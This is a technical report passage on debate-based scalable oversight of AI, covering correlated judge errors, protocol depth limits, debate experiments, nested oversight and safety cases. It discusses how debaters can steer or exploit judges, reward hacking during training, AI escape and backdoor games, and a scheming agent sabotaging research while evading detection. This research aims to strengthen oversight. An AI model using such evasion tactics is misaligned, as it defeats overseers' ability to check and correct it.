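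Some of these questions are matters of interpretation on which people disagree, so an "error" may be a defensible reading. The pattern is similar for legal questions with set answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

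Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with recent models. Their judges had to pick the better of two responses:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
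|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the second row come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was little more than one percentage point more accurate than the average model. If their errors had been independent, its accuracy would have been about 98%. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent but its verdicts less accurate, so a developer shouldn't choose a panel by its effective size alone.

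Wrong reference labels may explain part of the high correlation. If 3% of the labels were wrong, three judges with independent true error rates of 5% would appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of about 0.33, because judges who answered correctly would all be marked wrong whenever the label was wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation in their main panel of small models. But those models get more than a third of the questions wrong, so wrong labels affect their results much less.

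The judge's errors can also be correlated with the debaters' errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by the overlap in their mistakes, and found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. If Alice, Bob and the judge are versions of the same model, an error that all three share could go unchallenged.

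People share errors too, though apparently fewer than models do. Kohli's figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. But some human biases may be widespread, and *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

### A limit on depth

Shared errors limit how many levels of splitting are useful. The calculation below is this report's own. It extends the protocol by Li and colleagues, whose model has a judge that makes no errors.

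In that protocol, a lying Alice ends up defending a false sub-claim in at least a fraction ρ^(−d) of the runs, unless she has already lost. Suppose the judge misjudges up to a share η of the sub-claims that the runs reach. An honest Alice can then lose up to η of her runs, because the judge may reject true sub-claims. A liar may lose as few as ρ^(−d) − η of hers, if all the judge's mistakes consist of accepting her lies. The number of losses distinguishes the two only if ρ^(−d) − η is greater than η, which means

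ρ^(−d) > 2η.

With η = 1%, the right-hand side is 2%. For ρ = 4, two levels give 1/16 = 6.25%, which is enough, but three levels give 1/64 ≈ 1.6%, which isn't. The greatest depth that satisfies the condition depends on ρ and η as follows:

| Judge's error rate η | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Within the limit, counting losses instead of rejecting Alice after the first one also solves the problem of false alarms. At η = 1%, ρ = 4 and two levels, an honest Alice loses at most 1% of her runs and a liar at least 5.25%. If we use 340 runs and reject Alice when she loses more than eight, the chances of rejecting an honest Alice and of accepting a liar are both below 1%. With an error-free judge, 74 runs are enough. Beyond the limit, more runs don't help, because an honest Alice and a liar can lose equally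 often.

The limit is less strict if the judge makes only one kind of mistake. If the judge never rejects a true sub-claim but misses some lies, the condition is only ρ^(−d) > η, which allows three levels in the example. The same condition applies if the judge catches every lie but rejects some true sub-claims.

The table treats the judge's error rate η as fixed, but splitting a claim is meant to lower it by producing smaller sub-claims that are easier to judge. Each extra level of splitting reduces a liar's guaranteed losses by a factor of ρ. If each level also reduces η by at least that factor, a debate that meets the condition at one depth will meet it at every greater depth. Nobody seems to have measured how fast η falls with depth.

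The most doubtful assumption is that η stays at 1% whatever Alice does. She chooses how to split each claim, so she can steer the debate towards questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge errs on 1% of ordinary questions about research, mostly ones about statistical significance. If Alice makes every lie end in a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge accepts all her lies and she never loses. The relevant error rate is therefore the one on questions that trained debaters produce, which could be many times higher than the rate on ordinary questions. The calculation also assumes that Bob picks sub-claims with the prescribed probabilities. A dishonest Bob could steer an honest Alice towards true sub-claims that the judge tends to reject, so it is safer to have a simple program pick them.

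### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a protocol for a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction η of the questions drawn from some distribution, when we don't know which ones. One debater, Bob, may choose any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction η of that distribution and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such replacement.

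Suppose a claim needs the support of at least 50 of 99 papers, the distribution covers only the questions about these papers, and η is 5%. Bob can then replace up to four answers. If 66 papers support the claim, he can only reduce the count to 62, so Alice wins. If 50 support it, Bob wins by replacing one answer. The rule favours arguments with a wide margin, much as a limit on ρ does.

The result depends heavily on the choice of distribution. If the distribution covers all the questions that people normally answer, the 99 papers are a tiny share of it, and Bob can replace every relevant answer. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection, using the example of an idealised judge who can tell whether any computer program eventually stops. The answers that matter for one program are a tiny fraction of all the answers, so Bob could overrule all of them and Alice would hardly ever win.

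An error rate measured on ordinary questions may also understate how often the judge errs in debates, as Irving himself points out. Trained debaters may concentrate on strange questions, most of which fall within the small share that the judge gets wrong. Developers can run the debaters to see which questions they produce, but must still assume that the judge is reliable on those questions.

Bob's set could be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, to represent it. The protocol works like this:

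1. Bob sees the question, and the developer saves a copy of him at that moment.
2. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the judge, the protocol asks Cliff whether to reject it, and then resets him to the saved state.
3. If Cliff rejects the question, Bob can choose the answer.
4. The protocol also tries Cliff on random questions from the distribution to make sure that he doesn't reject too many.

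Resetting Cliff keeps his decisions consistent, and testing him takes computing power but no human time. But Cliff has to anticipate the whole debate before it starts. Building him up gradually would be easier for Bob, but different branches of the argument can lead to the same question, and Irving doesn't know how to divide the allowed rejections among the branches. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

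Someone then has to choose η. In another comment, a reader asked how anyone could measure it on questions whose true answers nobody knows. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judgements with those of expert teams who have more time, where this is possible. The other was to raise η until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. This would show how much protection is possible while the protocol remains useful, but not whether it is enough. For prover-estimator debate, AISI lists the related open problem of whether Bob could block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

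### Is the evidence independent?

A judge can assess each piece of evidence correctly and still go wrong by counting the same evidence several times. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a safety assessment that combines several research results. As part of it, the judge must decide how relevant an experiment on a particular test model is to whether a new AI system is scheming (secretly working against its developers). If the judge overestimates the experiment's relevance, every assessment that relies on it could be invalid.

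Suppose an assessment rests on four results, each with a 10% chance of being misleading. If the results are independent, the chance that all four are misleading is 0.01%. If all four depend on the same test model, that chance could be as high as 10%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate and related methods may fail on such tasks because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

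AISI points out that human biases are strongly correlated both between judges and over time, so asking the same person again next month may not help either. It has asked researchers to find ways of testing independence in fields such as engineering, mathematics and science, and suggests that the answer may differ between experimental evidence and conceptual arguments. It also asks whether oversight protocols could themselves be used to settle questions about independence. This might work when the connection is easy to point out, such as when Bob can show the judge that two studies use the same dataset. It would be harder if two arguments seemed convincing only because they appealed to the same bias, since the judge would have that bias too.

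*JuryProbe* (2026) offers a more practical approach for panels of AI judges. It uses deliberately corrupted factual claims to estimate how often the judges wrongly accept the same false claim. When this rate is high, it doesn't count the panel's agreement as evidence and instead sends the accepted claims to be checked against source material. This check needs a source that contains the answer, which exists for many factual claims but not for a judgement about whether a research plan is safe.

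## Does accuracy rise with more rounds and checks in experiments?

The theorems describe debaters who argue as well as their compute allows. Experimenters use existing language models, so they vary the number of rounds (one or three) or the number of drafts of each argument (one or four) and measure how often a judge reaches the right verdict. In most of these experiments, extra rounds did not measurably change accuracy. The main exception is a 2026 study whose debaters were trained to win.

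Researchers use the word "debate" for two activities. In adversarial debate, which the theorems are about, the debaters try to convince a judge who is usually weaker than they are. In cooperative *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the group's answer is the final majority answer. No model in a cooperative debate gains by hiding or exposing an error, so the results are weak evidence of how well adversarial debate works as oversight.

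### More rounds with untrained debaters

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) recounts that one-turn and two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 study had more success with strong human debaters, but not with GPT-4 as the debater.

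In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, models that had read a story debated before a judge who hadn't. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues reported that neither adding rounds nor letting the judge ask questions improved accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues then ran a much broader test, with nine tasks of 128 questions each and about five million model calls. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. By default, a debate had three rounds, and in each round a debater wrote four drafts and used the one it rated most persuasive. Their variations cover all four of the budgets from the first section:

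| Budget | Change | Effect on the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | three instead of one | no significant difference |
| Debater compute | best of four drafts instead of one | no substantial difference |
| Judge calls | a second debate with the answers in the opposite order | no significant difference on average |
| Judge's thinking | step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | worse, or no significant difference |

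These null results don't rule out small effects. The three tasks (of nine) that hid an article from the judge have 384 questions in total. For a single judge who is right about 75% of the time, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about six percentage points, or somewhat less because both conditions use the same questions. The experiments could easily miss a two-point gain from extra rounds.

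Debate also had limited room to help. On the tasks with an article, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with no help, but all of them did better still when they read the article. On text tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had a small advantage or none. The advantage was barely statistically significant for GPT-3.5 and not significant for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

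The debaters had no training in debate, so this is a weak test of the theory. Their developers had also trained them to be honest, which may have handicapped the one defending the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues describe the results on rounds and drafts as mildly negative signs. They add that rounds might matter more if debaters learned in training to use later rounds to attack their opponent's earlier claims.

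### Training the debaters to win

Training could change how debaters use their rounds. The first attempt to train debaters for oversight, in 2023, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. The judge's confidence at the end showed which speech had worked better, and training made the model more likely to write speeches of that kind. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts.

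On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. The trained version won 67% of its debates against the other versions, up from 31%, and quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Nobody had given it the correct answers or rewarded it for making the judge accurate.

The second round contributed little. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with several forms of *consultancy*, in which a model argues for an assigned answer without an opponent:

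| What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Speeches for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Speeches for both answers, read together | 75% |
| Debate, in which the two sides can reply to each other | 77% |

The judge gains seven of the nine points between the first row and the last just from seeing and comparing arguments for both answers. The last two points may not come from the replies either. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training against an opponent discourages tricks that work on the judge. Models trained without an opponent used fewer quotations and repeated themselves more, and their success with the trained judge carried over less reliably to a different judge.

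These debaters were trained to win, as the theory requires, but the experiment otherwise differs greatly from the situation the theory describes. The judge was a more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story. A dishonest debater could quote selectively, but an opponent with the same text could quote the rest, so the task doesn't show what happens when neither debater can find the flaw. Because refutation hardly affected the verdicts, the four-point gain doesn't support the claim by Irving and colleagues that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

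### When one critique is enough

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge the same information as the debaters. A *proposer* solved a problem, a *critic* said whether the solution was right, both argued for two rounds, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic could agree with the proposer, so neither had to argue against its own assessment. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's evaluation set, which require working out how grids of symbols change.

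The measure was macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column shows how much it rose compared with a debate without the critic:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 |
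| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. The first gain depends on the prompt's wording and was 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Debate seems to help only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. The three pairings where debate helped were also the most capable, so general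 ability could explain part of the pattern.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the judge's rejection rate for correct solutions roughly unchanged. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

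Again, removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. If a critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can check it immediately, which may leave little to argue about. A single critique suits these tasks because their flaws are easy to demonstrate once found. The result is less informative about a research report, where the proposer may have a plausible answer to the first objection. Elasky and colleagues did not train the debaters and leave open whether rebuttals would help during training.

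### An extra round during training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decides whether it is right. In the debate version, Bob adds a critique before the judge decides. The same model plays both Alice and Bob, and training rewards it for winning. The experimenters used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy.

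The judge evaluated every solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Averaging the verdicts reduced only the judge's random errors. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of her solutions fell, because she was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob's critiques, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

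Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training went on, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important than the two-point gain. Developers without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps it there is safer than one they have to stop at the right moment.

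An extra round did help here. When the researchers made the judge still weaker, Alice learned to exploit it faster, but letting her reply to Bob's critique before the verdict compensated for this. A reply probably helps because Bob has also learned to exploit the judge, and Alice can answer an objection that sounds convincing but is wrong. The result also fits the 2024 study's suggestion that rounds might matter more once debaters have been trained to use them. But this is one result on one kind of problem, so it doesn't show how accuracy would change with a fourth or fifth round.

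Debate training took longer to reach its peak. Half of each training batch went to Bob, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. The simpler method might therefore do better with a small training budget.

Giving the judge more to read made the outcome worse. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, although they left Bob less room to explain a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

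Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The debaters could already solve most of those problems, and Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues weakened them by limiting their private reasoning to 768 tokens.

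The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues matches the theory's conditions more closely than any other experiment so far, because its debaters are trained to win and become more capable than the judge. It still isn't a strong test of obfuscated arguments, because if Bob can't find the flawed step in a solution, he can solve the problem himself and show the judge a different answer. He couldn't do that if the claim were the conclusion of a long research report. Alice also doesn't split her solution into sub-claims, so the results don't test the formulas for width and depth.

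The eight verdicts came from a single model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested debates before several judges, although theorists have recommended such debates. If the finding in its title holds more widely, experiments with weak AI judges may also underestimate how much debate would help people.

### Adding levels of overseers

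Another way to put more compute into oversight is to use a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and checks the next, and so on up to the system that developers want to use. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this *nested scalable oversight*. Each level is a stronger model, whereas in recursive checking each level is a smaller part of one claim.

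They treat each check as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to evade it, and rate both with Elo scores, as in chess. If the evader's rating is x points higher, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(x/400)).

A player's chance of winning is 50% at equal ratings and 1 in 11 at a disadvantage of 400 points. Each model has a separate rating for each role, which depends on its general ability. Engels and colleagues model this relationship in three stages. Below some level of ability, a model can't play the game at all. Above that level, its rating rises linearly with ability until a second level, beyond which more ability makes no difference.

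In the simplest case, a point of general ability is worth one rating point in either role. Suppose the final system is g points more able than the first overseer, and the game gives an overseer an advantage of b points over an evader of equal ability. With n equal steps, each overseer faces an evader who is g/n points more able, so the evader's rating is g/n − b points higher. Every step has to succeed, which happens with probability

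(1 + 10^((g/n − b)/400))^(−n),

if the steps are independent.

Adding levels makes each check easier but also adds another check that can fail. For g = 1,000 the formula gives:

| Overseer's advantage b | 1 level | 2 levels | 5 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 90% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| 500 | 5% | 25% | 44% | 39% |
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0.004% |

When the overseer has a large advantage, the failure rate at each level is about 10^((g/n − b)/400), and the total failure rate is about n times that. The total is smallest at n = g·ln(10)/400, or one level for every 174 points of the gap. For a gap of 1,000 points this gives 5.8 levels, which agrees with the first row of the table, where six levels are best. When the overseer has no advantage, a single level is best, because each check succeeds only about half the time even with tiny steps, and all of the checks have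 to succeed.

Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings for four games by having language models play against each other. In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify the hidden killer among them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for sabotage in a program. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from a company. In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the evaders. They then fitted lines to the ratings and chose the best number of levels between 1 and 20. For a general gap of 400 points, the estimated chances of success are:

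| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate isn't comparable with the others, because the judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing, while a random player in the other games almost never wins. At this gap, the judge does hardly better than guessing.

The slopes of the lines are more encouraging for debate. On the TruthfulQA dataset, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were rated about the same as less capable ones. On BoolQ, another set of questions, capability made little difference in either role. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the evader more than the overseer, mainly because more capable models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

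All these success rates are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues ran single games between pairs of models, then calculated what would happen over several levels by assuming that ratings keep rising in a straight line and that the levels are independent. The levels may not be independent, because a model that gets past its overseer may help the next one do the same, and a mistake that the overseers share could recur at every level. The models also tried to evade oversight only because they were instructed to, so their ratings may differ from those of models trained to evade it.

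### Agents that seek agreement

In cooperative debate the budget is easy to increase, since anyone can run more models for more rounds. The fairest comparison is with a method that uses the same compute differently, such as taking a majority vote among independent answers. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, report such figures for the small model Qwen3-8B, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems and four sets of other questions:

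| Method | Mathematics | Tokens per problem | Other questions | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 62.3% | 1,500 | 61.7% | 800 |
| Majority vote among agents | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Majority of 16 answers | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Standard debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |

On the mathematics problems, debate was about as accurate as the vote among agents but used seven times as many tokens. On the other questions, it used eight times as many tokens and was 2.7 points less accurate. Adding more votes didn't reliably raise accuracy either, which fits the idea that shared errors limit how accurate voting can be.

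Wu and colleagues blame conformity, the tendency of an agent to give up a correct answer when most of the others disagree. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, found a related problem in debates between two weaker agents and a stronger one. When the stronger agent's initial answer differed from the weaker agents', the group chose the stronger agent's answer about 80% of the time if that agent spoke first and 59% if it spoke last, counting only debates that ended with one of the two answers. Having the stronger agent speak first also raised the group's accuracy by an average of 2.3 points over four sets of questions, without extra compute.

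In one example, three agents debated which criterion engineers use to select the dimensions of a key, the small piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. On its own, the stronger agent correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. After the two weaker agents chose the thickness of the key, it switched to their answer, and all three kept that wrong answer to the end. More rounds would probably not have helped, because no agent was still defending the right answer.

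Xu and colleagues decided how many rounds to run by testing 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in a pilot. They averaged the results over their combinations of models. Accuracy rose mostly between the first and fourth rounds and hardly changed afterwards. Agreement among the agents followed a similar pattern, which may explain why the gains stopped. Each question counts for two percentage points, so the pilot could have missed a small further improvement.

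Discussion also can't add information that the model lacked at the start if all the agents are copies of one model and have no sources or tools. Everything they write comes from the question, what the model has learned, and chance. Discussion can still improve the answer, since the model may know enough to find a mistake it missed on the first attempt. But further rounds provide no evidence against a mistake that all the copies share. In the QuALITY experiments, by contrast, each speech could show the judge a passage they hadn't seen.

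Outside information can also improve how a discussion runs. Wu and colleagues trained two small control programs on problems with known answers, but did not train the agents further. One program selects which of the other agents' answers each agent sees, and the second adjusts how much the agents vary their responses. With these programs, Qwen3-8B reached 72.3% on mathematics and 73.7% on the other questions, using less than a third as many tokens as standard debate on each.

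Agents that seek agreement can also help a judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared ordinary debate with a format in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the result. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper's explanation is that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two sophisticated opponents. This makes the format attractive for oversight, but the format also removes the models' incentive to expose each other's errors. If both models make the same mistake or want to mislead the judge, the judge will see only their agreement.

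## How should a fixed budget be divided?

How much accuracy a developer should aim for depends on how many mistakes the task can tolerate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works through one example of a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a datacentre with no outside connection. It works on a question for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The danger the safety case analyses in most detail is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

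### An error rate as the target

The safety case makes four claims:

- Debate training has brought the agent close to its best possible play.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers on at most a small share δ′ of questions.
- During use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, δ.
- At that rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

Nobody yet knows how to establish the first claim, because an agent might avoid trying some strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind.

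The third claim relies on online training. Developers keep using debates to judge the agent's answers and actions during use, and they retrain it at regular intervals, which corrects mistakes on new kinds of question. If we count losses in units of the worst single mistake, the total loss over T decisions is at most r·√T + δ′·T, up to constant factors, where r is the number of decisions between updates. With r = 10 and δ′ = 1%, the two terms are 1,000 and 100 after ten thousand decisions, but 100,000 and 1,000,000 after a hundred million. More frequent retraining lowers only the first term, so in a long deployment, money spent on more accurate oversight does more good than money spent on retraining more often.

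The fourth claim requires a count of bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session and needs 30 bad ones to sabotage a paper. At δ = 1%, it makes ten mistakes per session on average, and if they are independent, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million. But a scheming agent could keep the same average by making 30 in every third session and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every mistake does as much damage as possible, and rely on the resets to stop mistakes from adding up across sessions. The developers also use the final paper only if it survives several debates.

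This reasoning fails if a single action could be catastrophic. At an error rate of 1%, the agent is almost certain to make at least one mistake in 1,000 actions, and retraining cannot undo it. Keeping the chance of any mistake in those 1,000 actions below 1% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. The formula for the protocol by Li and colleagues implies that this takes only 2.5 times as many runs as a 1% error rate, but it assumes that the judge is always right. Confirming the lower rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test actions without a mistake.

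Buhl and colleagues tentatively suggest that, in such settings, developers could apply similar training to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They also suggest that human judges may make fewer errors where an error would do more harm.

### One design from start to finish

This example uses invented numbers. A claim rests on 10,000 small claims, each of which takes a person five minutes to judge, or 833 hours for all of them. Alice can reach them by splitting each claim into 100 parts over two levels or 10 parts over four levels. A claim holds if more than half of its parts do, and the limit on ρ is 4, so she has to show at least 67 supporting parts out of 100, or 7 out of 10. For δ = 1%, two levels need 74 runs and four levels need 1,179.

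The deeper design needs more runs because Alice can defend a false claim with fewer false small claims. When a claim has 67 supporting parts, she has to lie about at least 17 of them and at least 17 parts of each of those, which makes at least 289 false small claims. With 7 supporting parts, she needs only two lies at each split, so 16 false small claims out of 10,000 are enough.

Now suppose the judges independently err on 1% of the small claims. To keep the chance of rejecting an honest Alice below 1%, each judge call needs a majority of five votes in the wide design and seven in the deep one:

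| | Width 100, depth 2 | Width 10, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge calls | 74 | 1,179 |
| Votes per call | 5 | 7 |
| Total votes | 370 | 8,253 |
| Judge hours | 31 | 688 |
| Alice's answers per run | 200 | 40 |
| Alice's answers in all runs | 14,800 | 47,160 |
| Linear programs Bob solves | 148 | 4,716 |

Each wide split is more work for Alice, because Li and colleagues have her answer every part, but she makes far fewer splits. She can reduce the totals in the table by reusing answers from earlier runs.

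The judge hours don't include the time spent approving splits. If Alice always splits a given claim in the same way, a person has to approve at most 68 splits in the wide design and 400 in the deep one. The need for approval also limits how wide a split can be. Splitting the claim directly into 10,000 parts would need only 19 runs, but somebody would have to confirm that a list of 10,000 items is complete and fair.

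Changing one number at a time gives these judge hours, with the votes per call adjusted to keep false alarms below 1%:

| Change | Width 100, depth 2 | Width 10, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (ρ = 4, δ = 1%, η = 1%) | 31 | 688 |
| ρ = 2 | 5 | 31 |
| ρ = 8 | 123 | 11,003 |
| δ = 10% | 15 | 246 |
| δ = 0.1% | 46 | 1,032 |
| Judge's error rate η = 0.1% | 19 | 295 |
| Judge's error rate η = 10% | 80 | 1,867 |

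The sensitivity ρ affects the hours most. Doubling ρ multiplies the hours by 4 in the wide design and by 16 in the deep one. The deep design then takes 13 times as long as judging every small claim once. Raising the judge's error rate tenfold multiplies the hours by less than three, and cutting δ to a tenth multiplies them by 1.5.

A developer should therefore first put the budget into debater compute that finds arguments with wide margins and few levels. Margins can only widen so far, because under a majority rule ρ = 2 already requires every part to support the claim. The next priority is a more careful judge. Extra runs take little compute once the other choices are good.

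The votes help only if the judges err independently. If they all err on the same 1% of small claims, no number of hours will fix the deep design. A liar needs only 16 false small claims, and all of them could be among the 100 that every judge gets wrong. She might then never lose a run, while an honest Alice may lose some.

### Stopping early

Much of this budget goes to cases that are already clear. If the protocol collects the other four votes only when the first judge rejects a small claim, the wide design takes about 6 hours instead of 31. The deep design takes about 103 hours instead of 688, including ten more runs to make up for lies that the first judge misses. The protocol can also stop at the first confirmed rejection, so when Alice lies, the wide design needs at most 16 runs on average.

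Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, applies the same idea to evidence that builds up gradually. To compare two hypotheses, the tester keeps a running total. Each observation adds the natural logarithm of how many times more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other. The test stops when the total passes an upper or a lower threshold. To keep the probability of each kind of error to at most δ, the tester sets the thresholds at ±ln((1 − δ)/δ).

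Wald's test can reduce the number of runs in the wide design when the judges share errors. If they misjudge at most 1% of the small claims that the runs reach, an honest Alice loses at most 1% of her runs and a liar loses at least 5.25%. A test with a fixed number of runs needed 340 to tell them apart. Wald's test keeps a running total that starts at zero, adding 1.66 for each loss and subtracting 0.044 for each win. Alice passes if the total reaches −4.6 and is rejected if it reaches 4.6. She therefore passes after 105 wins in a row, and each loss adds about 38 to the number of wins she needs. Three losses in the first 11 runs are enough to reject her. On average, the test takes roughly 170 runs for an honest Alice who loses 1% of them, and between 100 and 120 for a liar who loses 5.25%. It adds latency, because the runs no longer all happen at once.

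Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used Wald's test to decide when to end cooperative debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each round, a judge model scored how closely their positions agreed, from 0 to 1. The test compared how likely that score was in debates that end in a right answer and in debates that end in a wrong one, based on 40 calibration questions for each dataset. The target for both error rates was 5%, and debates stopped after eight rounds at the latest. The results on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU) were:

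| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Model calls | MMLU accuracy | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote among the three models | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Debate with Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

On GSM8K the test used 3.7 times fewer calls than five rounds of debate. On MMLU it used 2.1 times more, because 99.5% of the debates ran to the limit. The expected number of rounds is roughly the threshold divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of agreement scores for right and wrong answers. On MMLU this divergence was close to zero. The agents' agreement score averaged 0.93 when they were right and 0.95 when they were wrong, so another round gave the test almost no information. A developer can see this in advance from the calibration questions and avoid running those rounds.

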